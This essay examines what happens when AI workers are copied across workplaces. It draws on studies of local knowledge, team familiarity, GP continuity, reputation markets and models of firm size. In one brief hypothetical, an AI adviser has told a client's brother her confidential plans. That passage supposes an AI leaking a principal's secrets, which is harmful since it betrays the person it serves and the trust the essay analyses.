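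John Zech and colleagues had shown in 2018 how such a failure can happen. They trained image-reading networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on. The networks could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one system, so recognizing the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis for those images, but it didn't help with images from elsewhere.

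In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model in response and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it with patients.

These were small models built for a single prediction, and none of them could take in a written explanation. A language model can take account of a local difference that someone has explained to it, but not one that nobody has noticed. In both of these cases, the developers didn't know what their model had picked up until someone tested it elsewhere.

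### Programmers on their own code

Software suits AI well because so much of the workplace consists of text that a model can read. It was therefore a surprise when a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed down programmers who knew their projects well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

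The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. Those they judged likely to have contributed include the developers' deep familiarity with their code, the tools' lack of access to unwritten knowledge about that code, and the tools' general unreliability. The trial doesn't show how much of the delay came from each. To measure that, METR would also have needed developers working on code they didn't know.

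The developers used early-2025 tools, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones for more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The margins of error were wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

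METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some of the keenest users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

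If a lack of local knowledge were the tools' main limitation, they should have helped most on young projects with little history. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, yet their estimated gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The two groups differ in too many ways, and the margins of error overlap too much, for this comparison to be conclusive. But it does count against treating the 2025 slowdown as proof that a lack of local knowledge is a fixed barrier. The models in the follow-up still lacked years of experience on these projects, but they were better programmers and could look through the code themselves.

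### Shorter instructions

Tests of AI on professional work usually supply the local knowledge along with the task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used realistic assignments written by professionals from 44 occupations. Other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons, and much stronger models have come out since. But the assignments came with full instructions and any files needed, and the test excluded work that required extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software, or talking to other people.

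Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on instructions cut to 42% of their original length, without details such as where to find a figure in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The model did worse and had particular trouble working out the context it needed. Some of the missing information was still in the files, so it was partly failing to find written knowledge.

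The experiment didn't include a comparison with people. A professional from another firm might also have done worse with the shorter instructions, and a real newcomer would have asked somebody, which the test didn't allow. But the experiment does show that a score on fully explained tasks overstates how well the same model would do when first used in an office, where nobody has written the explanation yet.

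### Engineers in the customer's office

Somebody has to write this knowledge down, and OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, now place their own engineers inside customers' firms to do this kind of work. These "forward-deployed engineers", a job that the data company Palantir made popular, connect the model to the customer's systems, find out how the work really gets done, and build tests of whether the model is doing it properly.

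Von Hippel would predict this. The developer's general skill is now easy to move, but the customer's local information is still hard to move, so the problem-solving happens at the customer's site. The engineers work much as the machine designers did when they kept driving out to the plant.

The practice of sending engineers to customers shows that local adaptation still takes skilled people, and that customers or developers think it worth paying for. It is weaker evidence about how long that need will last. A developer might send engineers mainly to win a large contract, or to learn what to build into the next version of its product. In either case, the number of engineers would be a poor measure of how hard the site was to learn. If much of their work turns out to be the same at every customer, the developer has a strong reason to turn it into software.

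### How a copy could learn a workplace

A model that is new to a workplace can make up for its lack of local knowledge in several ways, and the quickest is to read. An instance can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once and search the rest as needed, so it can go through a department's manuals and years of old messages before its first task. Von Hippel thought it far too expensive to move all the information about a plant to the laboratory in case some of it mattered. That now costs little where a workplace already keeps its knowledge in digital form. Reading may not always help, since long instructions made one small model worse at household chores in the ALFWorld game, and it can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

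An instance can keep unrecorded facts in a memory file, a set of notes that it adds to as it works and that later instances read before they start. A nurse then has to explain only once that a certain ward's weights are always in pounds. These notes have the advantages of a skill document, but they also preserve mistakes. An instance that draws the wrong lesson from one odd case will pass it on to every other instance at the site unless someone notices.

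The owner can also train the model on local records, as Epic later recommended for its sepsis model. This suits patterns that are hard to write down, such as how a particular scanner's images differ from typical ones. It has worked at scale for the support assistants that learned from a company's own chats.

Many instances at one site can learn faster together than one person can alone. Suppose a hospital has many small peculiarities, and each of them shows up in one case out of a thousand. Someone who handles 2,000 cases a year has met any given peculiarity by the end of the year with a probability of

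1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

If a hundred instances each handle eight cases a day, together they reach 2,000 cases in two and a half days. If each writes down what it finds and the others read it, every instance has learned 86% of the peculiarities before the first week is over. A hundred people see as many cases, but they don't read one another's notes on all of them.

This speed has limits. The hospital needs 800 cases a day to supply the instances, so a small clinic learns no faster with a hundred instances than with one. The instances must also recognize a peculiarity when they encounter it. Adding instances also doesn't speed up lessons that depend on slow results, such as a new discharge routine's effect on readmissions, which may take 90 days to appear.

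Once one instance has learned the site, the owner can copy its notes and any local adapter to every other instance there. This is the strongest reply to the objection from situated knowledge. The employer pays for the learning once per site rather than once per worker, and doesn't pay again when somebody leaves.

The copies would still have to keep their notes up to date. In the made-up hospital example, local adaptation cost $20,000 and 15% of staff left each year, so over five years local adaptation for one post cost $35,000 with people and $20,000 with copies. If 30% of the local knowledge also goes out of date each year, and replacing it costs the same for people and copies, the five-year costs rise to $65,000 and $50,000. The copy still saves $15,000, but that is 23% of the human cost instead of 43%. In a workplace that changes quickly, most of the cost of local knowledge doesn't come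 from turnover, and copying doesn't remove it.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel pictured an automated firm in which every AI copy arrives with intimate knowledge of the company's systems, but he later became a prominent doubter that models could acquire such knowledge. In his essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, including one that picks out good clips. He rates the results about five out of ten and complains that they didn't improve. A new human assistant, he argues, might start no better but would take correction, notice what worked and be far more useful after six months.

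Patel compares using written notes to teaching the saxophone by correspondence. One student tries to play and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play right away. No amount of notes would teach a student to play this way, because the skill comes from practice.

His two essays are consistent because the earlier one assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, while the later one describes what current models lack. He also expects models to overcome this lack. If models could learn on the job, he argues, one model could combine what its copies had learned in every job in the economy, and might become far more capable than any person even without further research advances.

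The missing ability is continual learning, which means updating a model's weights as it works so that it learns from experience without losing what it could do before. This is difficult because new training changes the same weights that hold the old skills, so a model can get better at one thing and forget another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Putting the new learning in an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but later updates to the adapter can still overwrite earlier ones.

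Judging by public descriptions, the leading AI products of late 2026 mostly work around the problem with memory files and periodic retraining. As in the ALFWorld game, notes probably work best for knowledge that is easy to state. A hospital's billing rules are fairly easy to state, while playing the saxophone, Patel's example, is extremely hard to put into words. Much office work falls somewhere in between.

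Continual learning could also complicate copying. If each of a hundred instances changed its own weights every day, they would soon become a hundred slightly different models, and combining what they had learned would be much harder than merging notes. An owner might prefer to collect the day's experience and train one shared model on it overnight.

Patel's argument seems to overstate what models can't do. The programmers in METR's follow-up had become reluctant to give up tools that, as far as is known, didn't learn from month to month. A model that is better at the general skill can often work out what a weaker one would have to learn from colleagues. His objection still holds for work where the local facts can't be read or worked out.

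### What customers won't share

Facts about one hospital are mostly useless at another, so a developer gains little by transferring them. But a consultant who has worked in fifty hospitals knows how they tend to differ and what to ask on the first morning at a new one. A model that learned from every site where its instances worked could gain the same advantage on a larger scale, and each new site would then take less effort to learn than the last.

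Customers have good reasons to prevent this. Patient records are confidential by law, and a firm that has spent years learning how to run its warehouses doesn't want a competitor to gain that knowledge through a supplier they share. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Von Hippel's definition of sticky information covers such cases, because it includes information that its holder chooses to withhold.

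Hospitals have partly solved this problem with federated learning. Each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the weights, which a central computer combines. Ittai Dayan and colleagues reported in 2021 that 20 institutions had used this method to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. On average across the sites, the shared model scored 16% higher than models trained on a single site's data. However, other researchers have reconstructed some training examples from weight changes, so the method does not guarantee that the records stay private.

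A chain that owns a hundred hospitals can usually let its AI instances learn from all of them under one set of rules, while a developer that serves a hundred separate hospitals needs consent from each. The chain can therefore more freely teach its AI how hospitals differ, though the developer may have a better AI cardiologist to copy.

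## Relationships and trust

A hospital can give a copied AI cardiologist all its records on a patient, including ten years of notes by a doctor who has just retired. The patient may still not tell the copy that she has stopped taking her pills, although she would have told her former doctor. A relationship consists of a shared history and what each side expects of the other, so part of it is in the patient's mind.

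Any skill a model has at building relationships, such as listening well or knowing when to press a client for an answer, is in its weights, so every copy has it. The operator can also copy the records of a particular relationship, such as old messages and notes, if the law and the customer allow it. But the operator cannot copy the client's attitude toward the model. A new copy may start with far better notes than any human successor would, but the client still decides whether to treat it as the adviser she knew.

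A relationship between two AI agents with the same owner is an exception, because each agent's side is stored in its weights and notes, and the owner can copy both sides together. Patel's idea of cloning a team that works well therefore makes sense for a team of only AI agents, but the clones would not have the original team's standing with its customers and suppliers.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbors treated his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, while merely relying on them may mean depending on their habits, fear or greed. A customer who no longer trusts a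 shop owner may still rely on the owner's wish for profit to keep poison off the shelves.

Trust also gives the trusted person some discretion. Baier describes it as a three-part relation in which one person entrusts something they value to another. Someone who tells a friend her troubles expects the friend to listen and keep them private, but usually not to fix them. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. People don't spell out most of these limits in advance.

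According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people who trust someone accept that they could be let down, and count on that person to be competent and willing. Beyond a certain point, the more they monitor that person, the less they trust them.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2002) gives an account of trust that doesn't require goodwill. On his account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason to treat my interests as part of your own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women who work for him well only because he enjoys having sexual fantasies about them. He wants the relationship to continue, and his behavior is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's account has difficulties too,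 since people often trust strangers without assuming they have goodwill.

It is unclear whether an AI model can have goodwill. Hardin's account is easier to apply, because the company that runs the model wants customers to renew their contracts. On that account, a client who confides in an AI adviser is mainly trusting the company. The employer example still applies, because a company can look after every interest its clients can see while neglecting hidden ones, such as how it uses their secrets.

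Reliance carries over to copies much better than trust does. A second Kant with the same habits would have served the neighbors just as well, because they cared only about when he went out. If a buyer needs only dependable behavior under similar conditions, evidence about one copy is evidence about the others. But when a client trusts one adviser with a secret, that does not mean she trusts a thousand copies with it.

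### Experts who change employers

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) provides some of the best-known evidence on whether people stay successful when they change employers. It studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The stars were chosen from rankings in *Institutional Investor* magazine, which polls the investors who use analysts' research, so the rankings reflect clients' opinions as well as the quality of the analysis.

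When a bank hired a star, the star's performance fell, the new team worked less well and the bank's market value dropped. A summary in CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* puts the fall in the star's performance at up to 20%. It attributes only 30% of a star's performance to individual ability and 70% to the firm, including its reputation, technology and team. This split can't be taken literally, because ability and the firm's support work together and nobody can observe either alone.

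A later study, *Can They Take It With Them?*, compared different kinds of move. On average, a star's decline lasted at least five years. The decline was worst for analysts who went to weaker firms and for those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Those who joined better firms, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

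The result for analysts who brought colleagues suggests that working relationships matter, although an analyst who can persuade a bank to hire a whole team may have been unusually strong already. Groysberg's explanation in *Transferable skills?* (2011) is that many professionals depend on networks inside their firm, which they leave behind when they move. Women were an exception and often continued to do well after a move. Groysberg thinks they had learned to rely less on internal networks, which men frequently dominated, and chose their new employers more carefully.

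An AI specialist copied into a new firm arrives without colleagues, like the analysts who did worst. But the first firm loses nothing, because the original keeps working there with the same colleagues and clients.

### Colleagues who know each other

Robert Huckman, who had studied surgeons at several hospitals with Gary Pisano, later measured what colleagues gain by working together repeatedly. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) draws mainly on data from 1,004 projects with 11,376 employees at Wipro, an Indian software company. Huckman and Staats counted how often a project's members had worked together in the previous three years and adjusted for team size. When this measure of familiarity was 50% higher, software had 19% fewer defects, and projects deviated from their budgets by 30% less.

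Team familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or managers did. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* found that years in a particular role were consistently related to results, but years at the company were not. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* found that familiarity helped more when colleagues had worked together in the same place. The Wipro studies are not experiments, though, and managers may keep teams together because they already perform well.

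Huckman and Staats also cite a NASA study in which tired flight crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who didn't. They add that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day together. The 73% figure means little unless we know what share of all flights happen on a crew's first day, which could also be high.

Familiarity helps partly because people learn who knows what and how to reach them. An AI agent can get much of this from a predecessor's notes. Its human colleagues also need to learn what the agent is good at and when to double-check it, but copying makes this easier than it is with a human newcomer. A nurse who has worked with one copy already knows a good deal about how another will behave, even at a different hospital. She would have to relearn some of this if the base model changed.

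Too much familiarity can harm a team. A study of professional basketball teams found that familiar players threw fewer bad passes, but very familiar teams made more errors, perhaps because opponents could predict their moves. Most of the research covers fairly routine skilled work, such as surgery and auditing. Huckman and Staats think creative teams may gain more from new members.

### Patients who keep the same doctor

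Family medicine has more data on long relationships than any other field here. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies covering more than 15 million patients, comparing people who mostly saw the same general practitioner (GP) with people who didn't. Patients with more continuity were probably 10% to 15% less likely to die prematurely and 10% to 15% less likely to go into hospital. They also made 10% to 20% fewer emergency visits.

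*Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) used records on 4.55 million people in Norway, where patients register with a named GP. Patients who had been with the same GP for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those in their first year with a GP, and those who had been with the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds. Another Norwegian study, *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, followed patients with chronic diseases. Among those with the lung disease COPD, patients who saw their own GP for less than a quarter of their visits for the disease had a 47% higher risk of dying within two years than patients who saw their own GP for at least three quarters of them.

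In these studies, researchers observed patients rather than assigning them to doctors, so Engström and colleagues don't claim that continuity caused the difference. Sicker people may find it harder to keep one doctor, and practices whose doctors stay may be better run in other ways. The researchers adjusted for health, and in eight of the studies they measured continuity before the period in which they counted deaths or admissions. This timing makes it less likely that the link arose because illness disrupted continuity.

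For an AI doctor, it matters which part of the doctor-patient relationship benefits the patient. Engström and colleagues distinguish informational continuity, where a doctor has access to data on earlier care, from relational continuity, where doctor and patient know each other. A hospital can give a copied AI doctor informational continuity immediately. Relational continuity includes the doctor's knowledge of how the patient normally looks and behaves, some of which could go into a record, and the patient's trust, which makes her more likely to take what the doctor prescribes. In one study, patients had an even chance of feeling that their relationship with a GP was deep only after eight consultations with that GP.

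The review can't divide the benefit between these parts, so it is unclear how much of the 10% to 15% a perfect record would preserve. A close relationship also has disadvantages. A doctor who feels for a patient may avoid a difficult subject and miss a diagnosis.

AI could improve continuity, since clinicians retire or move away and a patient could keep the same model for 15 years. But developers sometimes withdraw models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. These users still had their old conversations, but a full record was not enough to make the new model feel like the same companion.

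### A negotiator with a thousand clients

Suppose a company trains an excellent AI negotiator and runs a copy for each of 1,000 clients. Those clients form 499,500 pairs. If one pair in a thousand has opposing interests, copies of the same negotiator represent both sides in about 500 rivalries.

For example, a seller might accept as little as $80 million for a factory, and the buyer might pay up to $100 million. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at $90 million. If the buyer learns the seller's limit, it can offer $81 million, and the leak costs the seller $9 million.

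The operator can separate the records of the buyer's copy and the seller's copy more thoroughly than a law firm can separate two partners who talk informally. The seller's copy never receives the buyer's secrets, so it doesn't have to conceal them. But the operator may want to train the negotiator on all 1,000 clients' deals, and then what one client said in confidence could influence advice to its rival. Strict separation protects the clients but gives up the shared learning that made a network of copies attractive.

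Separation also doesn't stop the buyer from rehearsing against an exact duplicate of the seller's negotiator, which nobody can do when the negotiator is human. The buyer can describe the factory to its own copy, ask how it would negotiate for the seller, and practice against it repeatedly. This won't reveal the $80 million, but it may reveal how the seller's copy tends to open, when it makes concessions and how it bluffs.

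Loyalty is harder to guarantee than secrecy. On Hardin's account, each client can trust the operator because the operator wants to keep that client. A human negotiator with ten equal clients loses a tenth of his income if one leaves, whereas an operator with 1,000 loses a thousandth. If one client is a hundred times larger than its rival, the operator has a reason to favor it. But news of one betrayal could drive away all 1,000 clients, so the operator has far more to lose from a betrayal it expects them to discover. Clients would therefore want an outside auditor or a contractual penalty, so that they could rely on the operator without having to trust it as much.

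### An adviser restored from a backup

A woman who owns half of a family business talks to an AI adviser every week. Over the last year she has told it that she is seriously ill and plans to sell her share, and that her brother, the other owner, doesn't know. Then a fault destroys the running version, and the operator restores a backup from before that year.

The adviser is as skilled as it was the day before, and the woman trusts it just as much, but it has lost the knowledge that made her trust reasonable. It may recommend, in a report that her brother will also read, that the firm insure her life, which would require a medical examination. Because it no longer knows that there is anything to conceal, it wouldn't be careless or disloyal in doing so. The operator has to tell her what the adviser has lost, since she can't see this herself.

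If the operator kept the conversations separately, the adviser can read them and regain most of what it lost. She may then reasonably treat it as the same adviser. If the conversations are gone, she has to decide again whether to confide in it. Her confidence in the adviser, unlike its skill, came partly from how it had reacted to each earlier secret.

The reverse case is equally awkward for the operator. Suppose the adviser had told the woman's brother everything six months ago. The operator could restore a version saved before the leak, which would have no record of it, but the woman would still remember. She might accept the operator's assurance that it had fixed the fault, as people do with other products, but restoring the backup would not by itself give her a reason to.

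### Licenses, liability and access

Institutions can't rely on personal acquaintance, so they use formal substitutes. American doctors need a license from each state and permission from each hospital where they practice. A spy agency investigates a person's past before granting a security clearance, and still limits which files that person can open.

AI copies have an advantage when permission to do a job is granted to a product. Every new cardiologist has to qualify separately, but when the Food and Drug Administration clears a piece of medical software, the clearance covers every copy of that version. The agency has cleared more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. Substantial changes to a cleared device can require a new review unless the agency has approved a plan for them in advance. Retraining a model for each hospital may therefore make it fit local patients better, but the developer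 may lose some of the benefit of a single clearance.

Hospitals also need to know whether cleared software works on their own patients, as the failure of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan showed, but many don't check. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study of American hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of those using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data. The rest may have relied on the supplier's reputation or on tests done elsewhere.

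Someone also has to pay when a copy makes a mistake. A model has no money, so the claim falls on its developer, its operator or the professional who used it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurance may be hard to get. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* points out that two organizations facing different risks may make different decisions about the same AI system.

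The U.S. government authorizes the computer system on which a model runs for work with classified information. It has no clearance process that examines the model's character and past as it would a person's. Agencies can reuse much of one another's security reviews of cloud services, but each still decides whether to accept the risk and which data to connect.

A recent American case combined a license with liability. In January 2026, Utah began to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors had to review 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could handle that class alone, and the company took out malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions. The permission applied only in Utah. Other states could look at the results, but each would have to decide for itself.

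Robotaxi companies have had to earn access even more locally. By September 2025, Waymo had been charging passengers for driverless rides around San Francisco for about two years, but the city's airport still admitted its cars only in stages. The cars first had to operate there with a trained employee behind the wheel, then without one but carrying only staff, before they could carry the public. Waymo could copy its driving software into a new car in minutes, but it could not shorten the airport's trial that way.

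### One reputation for every copy

Waymo, however, came to the airport with a record of millions of miles driven elsewhere. Similarly, a copied specialist's record at one hospital may persuade a hundred others to hold a trial.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* explores this in a simulated freelance market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one of its skills. Clients can't see an agent's true skill, only its public reputation for that kind of work. The platform scores each bid in proportion to

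*q*^0.6 × *x*^−0.4,

where *q* is the agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, and *x* is its price as a share of the client's budget. Some random variation then stands in for clients' individual tastes. The formula shows how much a good name is worth. For an agent with a reputation of 0.6 to match the score of a rival with 0.9, it must charge only (0.6/0.9)^1.5, or about 54%, of the rival's price.

Reputation depends mostly on recent work. In the simulation of market concentration, each new result reduced the weight of earlier ones by 15%, so a job counted for about a fifth as much after ten more. Newcomers started with reputations near the average for their line of work.

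The 100 agents in that simulation acted at random and were not language models. Work became more concentrated when agents could do more jobs at once, because the agents with the best reputations could accept every job they won. It became less concentrated when jobs were more varied. The Gini coefficient is 0 when shares are equal and near 1 when one agent has almost everything. It fell from 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill to 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job and a separate reputation for each.

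A second experiment put eight language models into the market with two agents that followed fixed rules. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15.0% of the market by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation but took only 10.9%, so a good reputation was not enough to dominate. However, the rules let each agent take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, which made a monopoly impossible in this experiment.

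The paper's warning about monopoly is an argument in an appendix, not a result. The paper compares AI agents to software, where a few companies often dominate because another copy costs them little. Once all clients prefer the leader, its rivals get no chance to prove themselves. The paper suggests that a platform could prevent this by sending some work to agents with weaker reputations. The simulation leaves out computing costs, legal disputes and long projects, all of which could limit the leader's growth.

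Existing markets for AI agents may not yet work well enough for agents to build reputations. According to the paper, several sites where agents sell their services appeared in early 2026, but they did little to verify quality and their rating systems were weak. Opening a new account was also easy, so an agent with bad reviews could return under another name. This gives clients a reason to distrust newcomers in general.

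Even an accurate reputation may be a poor guide to how a copy will perform elsewhere. Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted Epic's sepsis model when the Michigan researchers published their test. Epic's reputation as a supplier probably helped the model spread faster than local evidence about it accumulated.

### When one copy fails

A shared reputation also spreads distrust. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked hard and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Within a week, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driving system.

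If a human taxi driver had hit the child, the authorities would have investigated that driver without asking whether drivers in Phoenix were safe. That question was sensible for Waymo because its cars in both cities used the same software. One copy's bad record is evidence about the others for the same reasons that a good record is.

A rival company, Cruise, shows how far the damage can go. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its driverless cars in every city. Its parent, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business the following year. California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the incident. Much of the distrust was therefore of the company's managers rather than the software, and repairing the model would not have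 removed it.

### Whether people accept AI advice

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust advice less because it comes from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it afterwards, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more readily. If customers react this way to a widely copied AI adviser, it could lose more goodwill over one visible error than a person would over the same error.

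Jennifer Logg and colleagues got the opposite result in 2019. In their experiments, ordinary people changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than from other people. Experienced professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight. The two results are compatible because most of Logg's participants hadn't just watched the algorithm fail.

In a 2024 study, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions and varied only the stated author. People who believed that AI had been involved, even together with a doctor, rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and were slightly less willing to follow the advice. All three studies recorded reactions to brief encounters, so they can't show how patients would feel after five years with an AI doctor that had usually been right.

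Much expert work doesn't require a relationship. Most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, and few would care whether the same one read the next. A company that orders software can test it. In these cases buyers want a reliable result, and an operator can give them evidence of reliability by logging everything its copies do and having someone check a sample.

Many jobs combine the two kinds of work. A cardiologist reads test results, which a colleague can check, and also persuades a frightened patient to have an operation. A hospital could give the first task to copies and leave the second to a doctor the patient already knows. For the tests, it would get most of the benefit of copying without asking patients to transfer their trust.

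Buyers who can check the work also have less reason to pay for a famous name. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* hypothesizes that cheap and accurate verification would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price. An owner of copies could then enter a new market more easily, but so could every competitor whose copies passed the same test.

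## Whether many copies add up to a strategic advantage

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves. A company far better run than its competitors could start copies of itself in other industries, and after fifty years almost every business might descend from it, but nothing like this has happened. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Branwen's explanation that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people, so a firm struggles even to preserve its own culture as staff come and go.

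Patel claims that the owner of a firm staffed entirely by AI could copy the whole company, not just its best teams, then give more money and computing power to the copies that did best. He slightly overstates the contrast with human firms, because franchises already copy the standardized part of a business, as Mail Boxes Etc. did in Israel. A company may also have succeeded because of luck or because its market had room for only one firm, and copying its staff wouldn't reproduce either.

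Cloning brings a strategic advantage only if many copies produce much more than a few and rivals cannot do the same.

### Skill, coordination and the size of a firm

Imas and colleagues built an economic model of what happens when firms can employ copied AI workers alongside people. It separates workers' skill from how well they coordinate.

In its main example, each worker has one score for coding and another for writing. A coder scores 9 and 1, and a writer scores 1 and 9. If *a* and *b* are the average coding and writing scores in a firm, the firm's competence is their harmonic mean:

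*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a firm's weaker skill limits its product. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with one of each averages 5 in both skills, which gives it a competence of 5.

If a firm's owner copies the coder a thousand times, the average scores remain 9 and 1, and competence remains 1.8. The copies do more work, but they are all equally weak at writing. By the same formula, a general AI model that scored 3 for both skills would beat every coder and writer in a one-on-one test but would still lose to a coder and a writer working together.

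Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In a firm with *m* workers, each worker produces

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *c* is the workers' average coordination score. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor shrinks as the firm grows if *c* is below 1, because people spend more time in meetings and lose details when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

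1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

workers. *L* doesn't appear in this formula, so doubling everyone's skill doubles output but leaves the best size of the firm unchanged. For workers with the same skill, the model gives these results:

| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker, relative to *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.96 |
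| Above 1 | No limit | Grows without limit |

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75. Raising it to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times larger but doesn't quite double what each worker produces.

When the coordination score is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so a single AI firm ends up supplying almost all of a large market. In the model, even AI workers with only average human skill take over the large market if their coordination score is 1.6. AI workers that score 12 for both skills but coordinate like average people still work best in firms of about seven. People keep their jobs more easily in a small market, which has too few customers for a giant firm to reach its most efficient size.

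A small improvement in coordination can have a large effect even when the AI's coordination score is below 1. In one example, AI workers have a competence of 4, compared with 5 for a balanced human team, and people won't work for less than a copy costs to run. All twelve human specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs.

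Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent one firm from taking over in practice. The threshold also matters less in markets of ordinary size than in the unlimited market of the theory. With a coordination score of 1.05, making a large firm ten times larger raises output per worker by only about 12%.

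The model also assumes that any firm can rent as many copies as it wants at the same price and that every firm just breaks even. A giant firm in the model therefore wins the customers without earning a monopoly profit, and a competitor that offered better terms could replace it. The model shows how copying could create giant firms, but its assumptions rule out any advantage from having copies that rivals lack.

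### A library of specialists

An owner could avoid the gap in the copied coder's skills by also copying a writer. Imas and colleagues' definition of what a group can achieve allows for specialized AI models, but their formal model has only one type of AI worker. Their extensions, including one in which workers divide their time among tasks, keep this restriction.

Their formula suggests that a library of specialists would avoid the limit on skill. A coding model that scored 9 and 1 and a writing model that scored 1 and 9 would together have a competence of 5, the same as the human pair. People would keep an advantage only in skills that no model in the library had.

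However, the library might coordinate less well than identical copies if its specialists were made from different models. Imas and colleagues expect copies of one model to coordinate easily because they have the same weights and can pass one another their complete working state. Suppose identical coders had a coordination score of 0.95 and a mixed library only 0.75. At their best team sizes, the identical coders would produce about 8.2 units each and the mixed specialists about 13.8. The library would still produce about two thirds more per member, but it would work best in teams of six instead of 34.

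*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) makes a more practical case for combining specialists. A specialist handles a narrower range of inputs, so it is easier to test, and human experts can check it against clearer standards. Its developer can also improve it without affecting the other specialists, whereas a fix to one part of a general model's knowledge often makes another part worse.

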